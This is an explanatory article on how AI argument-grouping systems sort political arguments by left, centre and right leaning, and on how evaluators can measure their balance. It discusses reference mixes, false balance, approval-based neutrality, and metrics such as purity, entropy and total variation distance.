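# Measuring political balance in AI systems that group arguments by left, right and centre

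## How AI systems group political arguments

An argument-grouping system is software that picks out the arguments in many articles on a contested issue, such as gun control or abortion, and sorts them into groups small enough for a person to read. Some of these systems also show how many arguments in each group come from the left, the centre and the right. Nearly every step between the article and the screen can favour or disadvantage a side, so anyone testing whether a system treats the three sides fairly needs to know what happens to an argument at each step.

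Developers build these tools partly because there is too much to read. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) notes that web searches and public surveys can turn up hundreds or thousands of arguments on one topic. *A Community-Based Approach for Stance Distribution and Argument Organization* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) uses a gun-control collection of 200 articles of about 930 words each. Reading all 185,000 or so words would take around twelve hours.

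The other worry is that some readers see only one side. Saha and colleagues hope that presenting rival arguments together will help break "filter bubbles", in which search engines and social media show people what they already believe. The Los Angeles Times has a similar aim for Insights, an AI tool that estimates where an opinion piece falls on the political spectrum and sets out different views on its topic. According to CTV News' *LA Times adds AI-generated counterpoints to opinion pieces*, the tool is meant to help readers understand differing points of view. Insights starts from a single article, so it is related to the grouping systems but is not one of them.

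### Arguments, stance and political leaning

Here, an argument is a sentence or short passage that gives a reason bearing on a contested claim. Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018), in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, count a sentence as an argument only if it offers evidence or reasoning for or against the topic. They don't count a sentence in their data that calls for the abolition of federal minimum-wage standards, because it makes the writer's position clear but gives no reason for it.

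Stance is the side an argument takes on one claim, usually for, against or neutral. Political leaning is where an argument, article or outlet falls on a scale from left through centre to right. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) explain in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* that a stance needs a target, such as a policy or a person, while an ideology is a stable system of ideas that covers many targets at once. They describe a left or right leaning as one way of expressing an ideology.

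Daffara and colleagues use an example from an online debate, in which the writer warns that criminals will get guns regardless of the law and that a ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens". This argument opposes the claim that the government should ban guns, but supports the claim that "citizens should be free to own guns". Daffara and colleagues label it right-leaning however the claim is worded.

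An argument's stance on gun control is distinct from its political leaning, although "against control" and "right" very often coincide in American politics. An invented example is the argument that police enforce gun laws mostly in poor neighbourhoods, so new laws would mainly put more poor people in prison. It opposes gun control, but its reasoning would fit on the left. "Centre" also doesn't mean "neutral". The sample centre argument that Saha and colleagues gave to survey participants favours sensible regulation that also respects constitutional rights, which looks more like agreement with the claim "more gun control laws should be enacted" than abstention. Researchers don't always keep these terms separate, and Saha and colleagues themselves use "stance" for the labels left, centre and right.

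### Collecting, extracting and linking

Collecting articles is the first step, and it can tilt the result before a model processes any text. In Saha and colleagues' gun-control collection, 50.5 per cent of the articles are labelled right, 27 per cent left and 22.5 per cent centre. In their elections collection, 46 per cent are labelled left and 28.5 per cent right. A system that kept these proportions would give the right about half of its output on guns and the left nearly half of its output on elections.

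Next, the software extracts the arguments and discards the rest, which is most of the text. When Stab and colleagues had crowd workers classify 3,341 sentences from web documents on gun control, 1,889 contained no argument, 787 supported gun control and 665 opposed it. Two expert annotators disagreed on about one gun-control sentence in ten. If a model recognised statistics more readily than appeals to constitutional principle, it would miss some arguments from the side that relies on principle, and readers of the finished groups would not see that they were missing. Some sentences also argue for both sides. *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (2019) gives an example on gun control and handles such sentences by allowing an argument to be only part of a sentence.

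Each argument then needs a political label. The cheaper method is to give it the label of the article or outlet it came from, without anyone judging the argument itself. Saha and colleagues use these inherited labels throughout. If a right-labelled article quotes a campaigner for stricter gun laws, the system records the quotation as a right-wing argument. The more expensive method is to have several people label each argument. Evaluators then report how far these raters agree, often as Krippendorff's alpha, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

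Developers commonly group arguments with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. This similarity mostly reflects topic. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three such models a claim and an instruction to find arguments on one side of it. Of the arguments the best model retrieved, 39.7 per cent were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training cut that to 2 per cent on similar data, but on another test set the share of arguments with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent. Although the study tested search rather than grouping, a grouping system built on the same models should also tend to put "guns make us safer" beside "guns make us less safe".

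Whether a system should group arguments from opposite sides together depends on what the groups are for. *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog* (Misra, Ecker and Walker, 2017) lets two arguments count as similar even if they take opposite sides, provided they address the same aspect of the issue. For example, one writer argues that gun bans have failed because countries with bans still have gun deaths, and another replies that fears of defenceless citizens cannot explain the lower murder rates in other developed nations. The annotation guidelines group these arguments together because two arguments can only contradict each other if they are about the same thing. Similarity is also partly a matter of judgement. When different people scored the same pairs of gun-control arguments, their scores correlated at 0.69, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly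 together.

### Two ways to form the groups

Key point analysis groups arguments under short statements called key points and counts how many arguments match each one. Bar-Haim and colleagues introduced the method with a professional debater, who wrote up to seven key points per side on each of 28 topics without seeing the arguments. Crowd workers then compared about 6,500 arguments with these key points and matched 72.5 per cent to at least one. Later systems produce the key points automatically, either by writing new ones or by selecting good arguments to serve as key points, and then match the remaining arguments to them. van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, require an argument to have the same stance as its key point, so all the arguments under a key point take the same side on the claim, though their political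 leaning can still vary for the reasons above. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, report that 9 to 10 per cent of arguments in a standard dataset were left unmatched. When they had people recheck the unmatched arguments on one topic, only about a third fitted no key point; the original matching had missed a suitable key point for the rest.

Community detection starts from a network instead. Each argument is a node, and a link joins two arguments that resemble each other. In STIC, the system that Saha and colleagues built, a link can stand for similar meaning, a common sub-topic, a shared keyword or a shared name. An algorithm then looks for communities, which Fortunato and Newman describe in *20 years of network community detection* (2022) as groups with more links inside them than between them. They concede that the problem is "not very well posed",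 since this definition allows many possible divisions. The most popular way to choose among them is a score called modularity, which compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share expected if links were random. Nobody has to write key points in advance, and opposing arguments can fall in the same community. For example, a community on the Second Amendment may hold both the argument that it guarantees a right to bear arms and the argument that it permits limits. But methods that maximise modularity can overlook small communities in large networks, so they may merge a distinctive argument with few adherents into a larger community. Some algorithms also take the arguments' labels into account. STIC's algorithm rewards purity, the share of a community's arguments that carry its most common label, and to that extent it favours one-sided groups.

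### Naming, cutting and display

A key point names its own list of arguments, but a community needs a separate name, which a language model can write from the arguments inside. That name can favour one side even if the arguments are evenly split, as "protecting the unborn" would for a community on abortion. Daffara and colleagues list "pro-life" and "illegal aliens" among the expressions that signal a side. STIC's label for one gun community, "National debate on gun control and gun rights", at least includes a phrase from each side.

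Groups are usually too long to read, so the system shortens them. Saha and colleagues, who limited groups to ten arguments in their experiments, tried dropping either the arguments with the fewest links or those scored lowest by a model trained to rate argument quality. Neither rule uses the political labels. The first looks risky for a side with few articles, because its arguments will tend to have fewer similar arguments to link to. The effect of the second depends largely on which side's style of arguing the quality model learned to score highly. A system can also drop whole groups. When Bar-Haim and colleagues prepared their dataset, they discarded every key point with fewer than three matching arguments, which removed 135 of 378. A public system with the same threshold would lose its rarest arguments, whichever side they came from.

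The system then displays the remaining arguments as lists with counts or as a diagram with a colour for each leaning. The designer has to choose which group comes first, and a hurried reader may read only that group.

### Balance in one community and in the whole output

The mix is the shares of left, centre and right arguments, measured either in a single community or across everything the system displays. The overall mix can be balanced even when every community is one-sided. Suppose a system shows thirty arguments, ten from each side, in three communities of ten. If it puts all the left's arguments in the first community, all the centre's in the second and all the right's in the third, the whole output has equal thirds, but each community has a purity of 1. If every community has equal thirds, however, the whole output must too, because its mix is the average of the community mixes, weighted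 by size.

A reference mix is the set of shares that an evaluator treats as balanced. It could be equal thirds, or it could match the shares in the source articles, in which case the right would get half on gun control. Whether to test balance within each community or across the whole debate depends on how people use the tool. Someone who opens a single community, such as one on background checks, sees only that community's mix. An analyst who surveys the whole debate may accept one-sided communities if the overall shares match the reference mix. Each key point list holds only one stance, so testing the balance of arguments for and against requires comparing several lists.

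Whether a summary looks balanced depends on what one counts. Bar-Haim and colleagues print a summary of arguments on the claim that homeschooling should be banned. Supporters have four key points with 105 matches between them, and opponents have six with 115, so the sides are nearly even by matches but not by key points. Yet the largest entry, with 61 matches, is the supporters' point that children need mainstream schools to develop social skills. Counting key points can also mislead because a system can split one idea into several. When Shi and Cocarascu asked people to strike out repetitions from the key points in the standard dataset, only 52.5 per cent remained. On compulsory childhood vaccination, five points in favour were reduced to two.

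Evaluators usually score a group's other qualities separately from its politics. Saha and colleagues score coherence (how well the arguments connect into a meaningful discussion), relevance (how closely they bear on the viewpoint at issue) and informativeness (how much a reader learns from them together). Ten well-chosen left-wing arguments for background checks could get top scores on all three. Saha and colleagues also surveyed readers, with a separate question about diversity of viewpoints, which is closer to a measure of balance. But a group with eight arguments from the left, one from the centre and one from the right is still lopsided, even though it includes all three sides.

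## What counts as balance on a contested question

Whether a group with eight arguments from the left and one each from the centre and the right is balanced depends on what shares it should have, and people can reasonably disagree about that. If the left wrote eight in ten of the source articles, the group reflects its sources. If eight in ten members of the public side with the left, it roughly matches public opinion. On a factual question where nearly every expert agrees with the left, it may overrepresent the other side. An evaluator therefore has to choose a reference mix before measuring balance.

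### Equal access or a mirror of society

Media researchers have argued over this choice for decades, mostly with newspapers and broadcasters in mind. They distinguish open diversity, which gives every viewpoint equal access however many people hold it, from reflective diversity, which matches coverage to the spread of views in society. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reviews 206 articles and links these standards to theories of democracy. People who want the media to mirror society use polls, votes or market shares as the benchmark, while those who see democracy as reasoned public debate want equal shares for the different viewpoints. Karppinen's *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity* instead follows the media scholar Denis McQuail in calling equal access "equality" and keeping "openness" for valuing new ideas for their own sake.

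With two sides, the reflective and open standards require the same mix of arguments only when the public splits evenly. If 70 per cent of people favour a policy, a reflective display of 100 arguments has 70 in favour, while an open one has 50.

The case for equal space is that a view's popularity is not a reason to believe it. Readers who want to make up their own minds have to follow each side's reasoning, and a minority's reasoning takes as long to explain as a majority's. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". AI companies have adopted versions of this idea. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude chatbot to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement, according to Fortune (2025).

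Giving each side equal space rewards views that almost nobody holds. From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the long-standing complaint that such rules create false equivalence and give air time to the fringe. Equal shares also depend on how the sides are counted. If an evaluator splits supporters of gun control into those who want a handgun ban and those who want background checks, and gives each group as much space as opponents, supporters' share of the display rises from half to two-thirds.

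Defenders of equal space can reply that a view should need some minimum level of support before it gets a share. That seems sensible, but it makes public opinion the test for inclusion again.

Public opinion could also be used to set the shares. Loecherbach and colleagues quote the media scholar Jan van Cuilenburg, who held that diversity in the media should always be compared with the variation that exists in society. Without that comparison, "more diversity" has no limit, and readers can get a false idea of what their fellow citizens think. Karppinen objects that media that reflect society also reflect its existing balance of power, and so tend to leave out the people whom public debate already leaves out. *Responsive diversity* (2020) rejects the reflective standard as obsolete and recommends that journalists represent all opinions equally while putting them in perspective. Polls are also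 hard to apply to argument-grouping systems, because these systems count reasons rather than people. The 70 per cent who favour a policy may all share one reason, while the other 30 per cent have a dozen between them.

Matching the proportions in the source articles is the most convenient standard, since the evaluator already has the articles. It is also defensible, because the output stands in for the articles, and equal thirds would misreport a collection like Saha and colleagues' on gun control, half of which leans right. But a collection may be arbitrary, and anyone can shift its proportions by publishing more articles.

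I would put the reply this way if the standard were a person's to defend: it tests the software, not the debate.

If 27 per cent of the source articles carry a left label but only 15 per cent of the displayed arguments do, the software has probably lost left-wing arguments somewhere between extraction and display, whatever the ideal mix is. An evaluator needs another standard to judge whether the collection of source articles was fair, because this comparison takes the collection as given.

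*Recommenders with a mission* (2020), a paper on diversity in news recommendation, treats no model of democracy as inherently better than the others and advises media companies to take a stance and evaluate their systems against it. The company has to declare its stance before it measures, because otherwise it can pick whichever standard its system passes.

### Evidence and false balance

None of these standards accounts for the quality of an argument. Climate reporting is the usual example of the harm this can do. Journalists who gave roughly equal attention to climate scientists and to people who denied human-caused warming followed a professional norm of balance but misinformed readers about the science. Researchers call this false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one.

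An influential study of American newspapers found that only 35 per cent of coverage from 1988 to 2002 accurately reflected climate science, according to Grist. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, repeated the analysis with 17 newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019. Two people coded each of 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 addressed the causes of climate change. Among these, 2,397 (90 per cent) presented humans as the main cause, 150 gave false balance, and 113 denied or played down the human contribution. The two studies covered different countries, so the gap between 35 and 90 per cent does not cleanly measure change, though McAllister and colleagues also found that accuracy improved within their study period.

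False balance about the cause of warming seems to have become uncommon in large newspapers. However, McAllister and colleagues found significantly less accurate coverage in three historically conservative outlets, Canada's National Post, Australia's Daily Telegraph and Britain's Daily Mail, and in the Sunday editions of the last two. A system that drew equal numbers of arguments from left and right outlets on this factual question could bring false balance back by giving extra weight to the less accurate outlets.

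Readers seem to take equal treatment as a sign of real controversy. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Reminding participants of the expert consensus reduced the weight they gave to deniers, according to Northwestern University (2022). Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes less encouraging experiments, in which quoting both sides made people perceive controversy even after they learned that experts agreed. A note about the consensus therefore probably reduces the effect without removing it. These experiments concerned news reporting, but an AI system that listed ten arguments on each side of "humans are warming the climate" would probably give readers a similar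 impression.

The alternative is to weight each side by the evidence or by expert agreement. McAllister and colleagues cite research in which 97 per cent of relevant scientists agreed that humans contribute to climate change, so a display of 100 arguments on that claim would include three from dissenters. Gun control and abortion are different because they also involve moral questions. Criminologists can estimate whether waiting periods reduce suicides, but they have no special authority on whether a free adult has a right to own a gun, and scientific evidence cannot settle the moral status of a fetus. Stray and colleagues similarly distinguish the question of whether climate change is occurring from the question of whether to tax carbon, although they add that facts and values are hard to separate, partly because people disagree about which sources deserve trust.

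Evaluators can still use evidence on a question of values if they apply it to each factual premise instead of to a whole side. For example, a system could flag a false statistic in an argument for gun rights without judging the moral claim beside it.

### Approval from both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), written for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that an AI system should answer a controversial question so that the same percentage of people on each side say the answer fairly includes their perspective. That percentage should also be as high as possible, a standard Stray calls "maximum equal approval". People can approve of an answer they didn't want if it fairly represents their view among others. Stray models this standard on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors aim for a text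 that the main parties to a dispute can all accept as an accurate account of their own views.

Stray rejects two simpler definitions. A system that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments and inconvenient facts. An "objective" system that stated only truths could still mislead by choosing which truths to include.

Stray and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a measurement. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of a response, from 0 to 1. A response is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The frontier requirement is meant to exclude responses that both sides dislike equally.

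To test this, the researchers took 200 prompts, mostly from Reddit posts, on 20 American issues and collected eight responses to each. Five were the default answers of different chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each argued for one side, and the third was a balanced response with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one response on each.

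| Response | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Grok's default answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Balanced response | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was on average as even as the balanced response, but both sides liked the balanced response better. The balanced response came out as the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues. These results are good evidence that giving two sides equal space tends to win approval from both. They are weaker evidence about the best mix for a system that groups arguments, because the study tested chatbot answers, had no separate category for the centre, and did not test other proportions, such as two paragraphs for one side and one for the other.

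The ratings also show that one side's opinion is a poor measure of balance on its own. When participants judged whether a response was fair, they rated one that argued only for their own side about as highly as the balanced one. An evaluator who surveyed only conservatives, or only liberals, could therefore mistake a one-sided response for a balanced one. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced response than for the conservative one, which Stray and colleagues put down to dislike of seeing the other side included at all. A low score given for that reason reflects the reader's attitude more than the mix of arguments.

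One objection is that people can approve of answers that are untrue. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments from their opponents and weak ones from their own side, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future work. Critics of formal equality also object that treating unequal parties equally can preserve the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a smaller group more weight than its numbers would, that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that the parties often dispute which of them holds the power. They accept that some situations may call for unequal weights.

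Deciding which views count as sides is hard. Stray would not normally have an AI system present the case for a flat earth, but would include it for a user who believes it, or if an important policy debate came to depend on it. Stray and colleagues suggest a more systematic rule, which is to choose *k* positions to represent *n* people so that every like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people is represented. Stray thinks evaluators may be able to handle only three to five groups. Three positions would guarantee representation only for groups that make up at least a third of the population, and five only for groups that make up at least a fifth, so a view held by one person in ten could still be left out.

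### Six evaluations of one gun-control display

Suppose a system displays 30 arguments on gun control, with 15 from the right, 8 from the left and 7 from the centre, in proportion to Saha and colleagues' source articles. Suppose also that every argument from the right opposes stricter laws and every argument from the left or centre supports them.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Match the source articles | Pass |
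| Equal thirds for left, centre and right | Fail: the right has five too many |
| Equal space for and against | Pass: 15 each |
| Match public opinion | Depends on the poll question |
| Weight by evidence | Depends on the factual premises, not the counts |
| Approval from both sides | Unknown until people on each side read it |

Suppose the developer corrects the failure by showing ten arguments from each leaning. The display then has twenty arguments for stricter laws and ten against, and gun-rights supporters would have good grounds to call it biased. The developer can't give the three leanings equal space and also give the two sides equal space here, because the centre isn't halfway between for and against.

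The balance that matches public opinion depends on the specific policy being discussed. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 Pew survey that found support in both parties for wider background checks for gun purchases. A display that matched opinion on background checks would include few arguments against them, even if the public were evenly split on gun control in general.

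Abortion produces the same conflicts. Someone who would allow abortion early in pregnancy and restrict it later might call themselves a centrist, but Stray and colleagues' survey offered only "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". That person has to pick one, and their choice may depend on how many weeks of pregnancy they have in mind.

### When left and right don't line up with for and against

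The gun-control example assumed that everyone on the left wants stricter laws, which is false. Magu and colleagues studied eight Reddit forums on gun policy and interviewed twenty users. The forums were conservative pro-gun, liberal pro-gun or liberal anti-gun, and the researchers knew of no conservative anti-gun forum. If two of the eight left-wing arguments in the display came from liberal gun owners, the count would shift from 15 on each side to 13 for stricter laws and 17 against, with no change in the political mix. If the system replaced those two arguments with left-wing arguments for stricter laws, an evaluator who counted only left, centre and right would not notice.

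The forums also differed in topic, with conservative pro-gun users writing more about elections and court rulings, and liberal anti-gun users more about news events and studies of gun violence. Software that groups arguments by topic could therefore produce one-sided communities without using political labels. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) makes a related criticism of diversity measures that equate political disagreement with diversity of viewpoints.

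A single left–right axis also hides other divisions. A voter may want higher taxes on the rich and strict limits on abortion, and neither "left" nor "right" describes both opinions. Stray and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main line along which their participants' answers varied. It was the familiar liberal–conservative one, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to it. Each participant answered only four of the twenty questions, so the estimates of how closely each issue follows this line deserve some caution. The broader finding doesn't depend on those estimates, since many participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

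What counts as left or right also varies between countries. Stray and colleagues code support for stricter gun laws as liberal, which makes sense in the United States. In Australia, a conservative prime minister, John Howard, led the effort to introduce strict gun laws in 1996. A system that applied American labels to Australian articles could label a conservative's defence of those laws as left-wing.

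The wording of a claim can favour a side even before anyone labels an argument. When Stray and colleagues searched an archive of American polls, they found three common ways of asking about guns. The first asks whether it is more important to protect gun rights or to control gun violence, which sets a right against something hardly anyone defends. The second asks whether people favour stricter gun control laws. The third asks whether to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership, so both options sound like policies. They based their own question on the third, asking whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights", though a liberal gun owner might want some of each.

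The choice of topics can change which way a chatbot appears to lean. In the study, most chatbots' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives on average, but on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most pleased conservatives more. On a test made up of issues like those two, the same chatbots would have appeared to lean the other way.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

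Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, conclude from difficulties like these that no AI system can be truly neutral. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also a political position. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone ranks first. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. They add that training data and human feedback carry biases, and that because language models are probabilistic, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

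These points apply to a grouping system to different degrees. The point about the centre is damaging for a chatbot that tries to be neutral by giving moderate answers. A system that displays all three leanings doesn't have to take a position itself, though its designers would be wrong to treat the centre's arguments as the impartial ones. The point about inaction applies directly to matching the proportions in the source articles, because leaving them alone favours the side that published more. The problem of verification seems weaker here, because an evaluator can count arguments or survey readers without knowing what the developer intended.

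I think the argument shows that a system cannot be neutral in every sense at once.

Evaluators may still be able to measure neutrality in one chosen sense, and Fisher and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

Three of the eight approaches are closely relevant to argument grouping. "Reasonable pluralism" means presenting all reasonable viewpoints, which is roughly what these systems attempt. Its drawbacks are long outputs, the risk of false balance, and the need for someone to decide what is reasonable. "Output transparency" means labelling biased content as biased, similar to tagging an argument as left or right, although Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people who know about the bias. "Uniform neutrality" means treating users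 and comparable topics consistently. A developer who followed it could not give left, right and centre equal space on guns but divide the space by their share of sources on elections.

The other five suit chatbots or whole markets better. A system can refuse to answer, give a related answer that avoids the question, mirror each user's politics, or publish an account of its overall biases, and a market can offer many systems with different leanings. Mirroring the user is called "reflective neutrality". It is easy to confuse with reflective diversity but has almost the opposite effect, because each reader sees their own side instead of the range of views in society.

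Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations chatbots used in practice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave pluralistic answers to 99.3 per cent of the study's political opinion questions. An answer counted as pluralistic if it presented several viewpoints, regardless of how much room or care each one got, so an answer that gave eight sentences to one side and one to the other could still count.

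Stray and colleagues (2026), replying in part to Fisher and colleagues, agree that a system probably cannot avoid taking some view unless it refuses to answer. Drawing on the theory and practice of conflict mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. On that definition, a system that rests on values can still succeed if people who disagree with each other both accept the result. The main value behind their own approach, which they state openly, is the equal dignity of the people who hold opposing views. Their case for equal approval depends on that, not on the views being equally good. Someone who thinks an answer should follow the better argument, even if that loses one side's trust, has no reason to accept their definition.

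## Putting a number on the mix

After choosing a reference mix, an evaluator measures how far a community departs from it. Saha and colleagues do this with labels instead of numbers, giving each community one of seven: left-aligned, right-aligned, centre-aligned, left and right-aligned, left and centre-aligned, right and centre-aligned, or mixed.

Their paper defines these names in two ways. Under the formal definition, the name depends on which labels are present. A community with only left arguments is left-aligned, and adding a single argument from the right makes it left and right-aligned. In the instructions for survey participants, the name depends on each leaning's share of the arguments. A community is left-aligned if most of its arguments lean left, two-sided if it has "nearly an even distribution" between two leanings, and mixed if it is nearly even among all three.

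A community with eight arguments from the left, one from the centre and one from the right is mixed under the formal definition but left-aligned under the instructions. Such conflicts would be common. Ten arguments can be divided among three labels, with at least one of each, in 36 ways, and in 18 of these one label has six or more. All 36 are mixed under the formal definition. Survey participants saw a viewpoint name with each community. If the software followed the formal definition, people who had just read that "mixed" means nearly even could have seen that word above a community with eight left-wing arguments.

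The instructions also set no cut-off for "nearly even". A community with three arguments from the left, two from the centre and five from the right has no majority, and five to three is hardly even, so none of the seven names clearly fits. Yet this is the closest ten arguments can come to the shares in the gun-control source articles (27, 22.5 and 50.5 per cent). A cut-off would settle the name, but two communities that differed by one argument could still get different names.

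### Purity and entropy

Let *l*, *c* and *r* be the shares of left, centre and right arguments in a community, so that they add up to 1. Purity is the largest of the three:

purity = max(*l*, *c*, *r*)

Purity is the share of a group's arguments that have its most common label. It is 1 when every argument has the same label and one third when left, right and centre have equal numbers of arguments. *EVA* (Citraro and Rossetti, 2019), which introduced the algorithm STIC uses to find communities, gives a more general version for items with several kinds of label. That version reduces to this formula when there is only one kind.

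Purity does not reflect how the arguments outside the largest side are divided. A community with six arguments from the left and four from the centre has a purity of 0.6, and so does one with six from the left, two from the centre and two from the right. Citraro and Rossetti score a set of communities by the plain average of their purities, which gives small communities as much weight as large ones. If a system produces one community of thirty arguments split evenly between the three sides and two all-left communities of three arguments each, the average purity is 0.78, even though 30 of the 36 arguments are in the evenly split community. Weighting by size lowers the average to 0.44.

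Entropy uses all three shares. It measures how uncertain the label of a randomly chosen argument is:

*H* = *l* log₂(1/*l*) + *c* log₂(1/*c*) + *r* log₂(1/*r*)

A side with no arguments adds zero. The result ranges from 0 bits when all the arguments share a label to about 1.58 bits when the sides are equal. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023), an audit of an AI model that makes ethical judgements, divides the result by that maximum to give a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, the community of six and four scores 0.61 and the community of six, two and two scores 0.86.

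Rystrøm also uses a formula for "contention", or disagreement within a population, which is easier to explain than entropy and gives similar results. It is the chance that two randomly chosen people hold different positions, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. Applied to arguments instead of people, it gives 0.93 for the community of three, two and five, compared with 0.94 for entropy.

Neither formula shows which side has more arguments. *The Divergence Index* (Roberto, 2015), a paper on measuring segregation, illustrates the problem with a university where 75 per cent of students are women and an engineering course where 75 per cent are men. The course and the university have the same entropy, but men are heavily over-represented on the course. Likewise, a gun-control community with five arguments from the left and three from the right has the same entropy as one with three from the left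 and five from the right. If the source articles lean right, only the second community resembles them.

### Distance from a reference mix

Total variation distance brings the reference mix into the calculation. If the reference shares are *l*₀, *c*₀ and *r*₀, the distance is half the sum of the gaps:

distance = ½ (|*l* − *l*₀| + |*c* − *c*₀| + |*r* − *r*₀|)

The distance is the share of arguments that someone would have to swap for arguments from other sides to reach the reference mix, so a distance of 0.2 means swapping two in ten. Like this distance, the dissimilarity index, which Roberto describes as the most popular measure of residential segregation, is half a sum of absolute gaps.

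For the gun-control community of three, two and five, the gaps from the source mix are 0.03, 0.025 and 0.005. The distance is half their sum of 0.06, or 0.03. The table compares this community with four others. It uses article shares as the source mix, which assumes that articles from each side supply similar numbers of arguments.

| Left, centre, right | Purity | Entropy, 0 to 1 | Distance from equal thirds | Distance from source mix |
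|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5, 0, 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Which of the first two communities is better depends on the reference mix. The 4, 3, 3 community is better when the reference is equal thirds, and the 3, 2, 5 community is better when it is the source mix. Each is the best a group of ten can do by that standard, though ten doesn't divide evenly by three, so no group of ten can match equal thirds exactly. A developer could therefore build the best possible community by one standard, and an evaluator using the other could mark it down.

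The same reversal appears with Roberto's own index, relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence), so the choice of formula doesn't cause it. This index multiplies each side's share by the logarithm of its ratio to the reference share and adds up the results. By this measure, a 3, 2, 5 split is 0.100 bits from equal thirds and 0.004 bits from the source mix, while a 4, 3, 3 split is 0.014 bits from equal thirds and 0.126 bits from the source mix.

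Purity and entropy don't require a separate reference mix, but under both measures the ideal is equal thirds of left, right and centre. An evaluator who reports high entropy as evidence of balance is therefore using equal thirds as the standard, perhaps without meaning to.

Total variation distance can also hide how a community differs from the source mix. The communities 5, 2, 3 and 5, 0, 5 are both 0.23 from that mix, although the first has too few arguments from the right and the second has none from the centre. The distance also doesn't show which side is favoured, since 3, 2, 5 and 5, 2, 3 are equally far from equal thirds. Subtracting the left's share from the right's does show this, giving +0.2 for 3, 2, 5, −0.2 for 5, 2, 3 and about +0.24 for the source articles. This difference can't replace the distance, because it is zero both for 5, 0, 5 and for a community made up entirely of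 centre arguments. Printing the three shares beside any score avoids most of these problems.

### "Balance" in fair clustering

Computer scientists have a separate literature on fair clustering, which tries to give groups such as men and women proper representation in every cluster. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, define balance for items of two colours. If a cluster has *R* red items and *B* blue ones, then:

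balance = min(*R*/*B*, *B*/*R*)

Equal numbers give 1, and a cluster of a single colour gives 0. The balance of a whole set of clusters is that of its worst cluster, so one all-left community gives the output a score of 0 even if the other five are evenly split. This rule suits a tool whose readers may open only one community. It is less suitable for comparing two systems that each have one single-colour community, because both score 0 however balanced the rest are.

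With left and right as the two colours, a community with 3 left, 2 centre and 5 right arguments has a balance of 0.6. A community with 5 left, 0 centre and 5 right scores a perfect 1 despite having no centre arguments, because the formula counts only left and right. Balance therefore suits arguments for and against a claim better than arguments from three political leanings.

Chierichetti and colleagues also point out that no division of a collection into groups can be more balanced than the collection itself. The gun-control collection has 54 left articles and 101 right ones, so its left–right balance is 0.53. If a system must place every article in a group, at least one group will score 0.53 or lower. To meet an evaluator's target of 0.8 in every group, the developer would have to leave out articles from the right.

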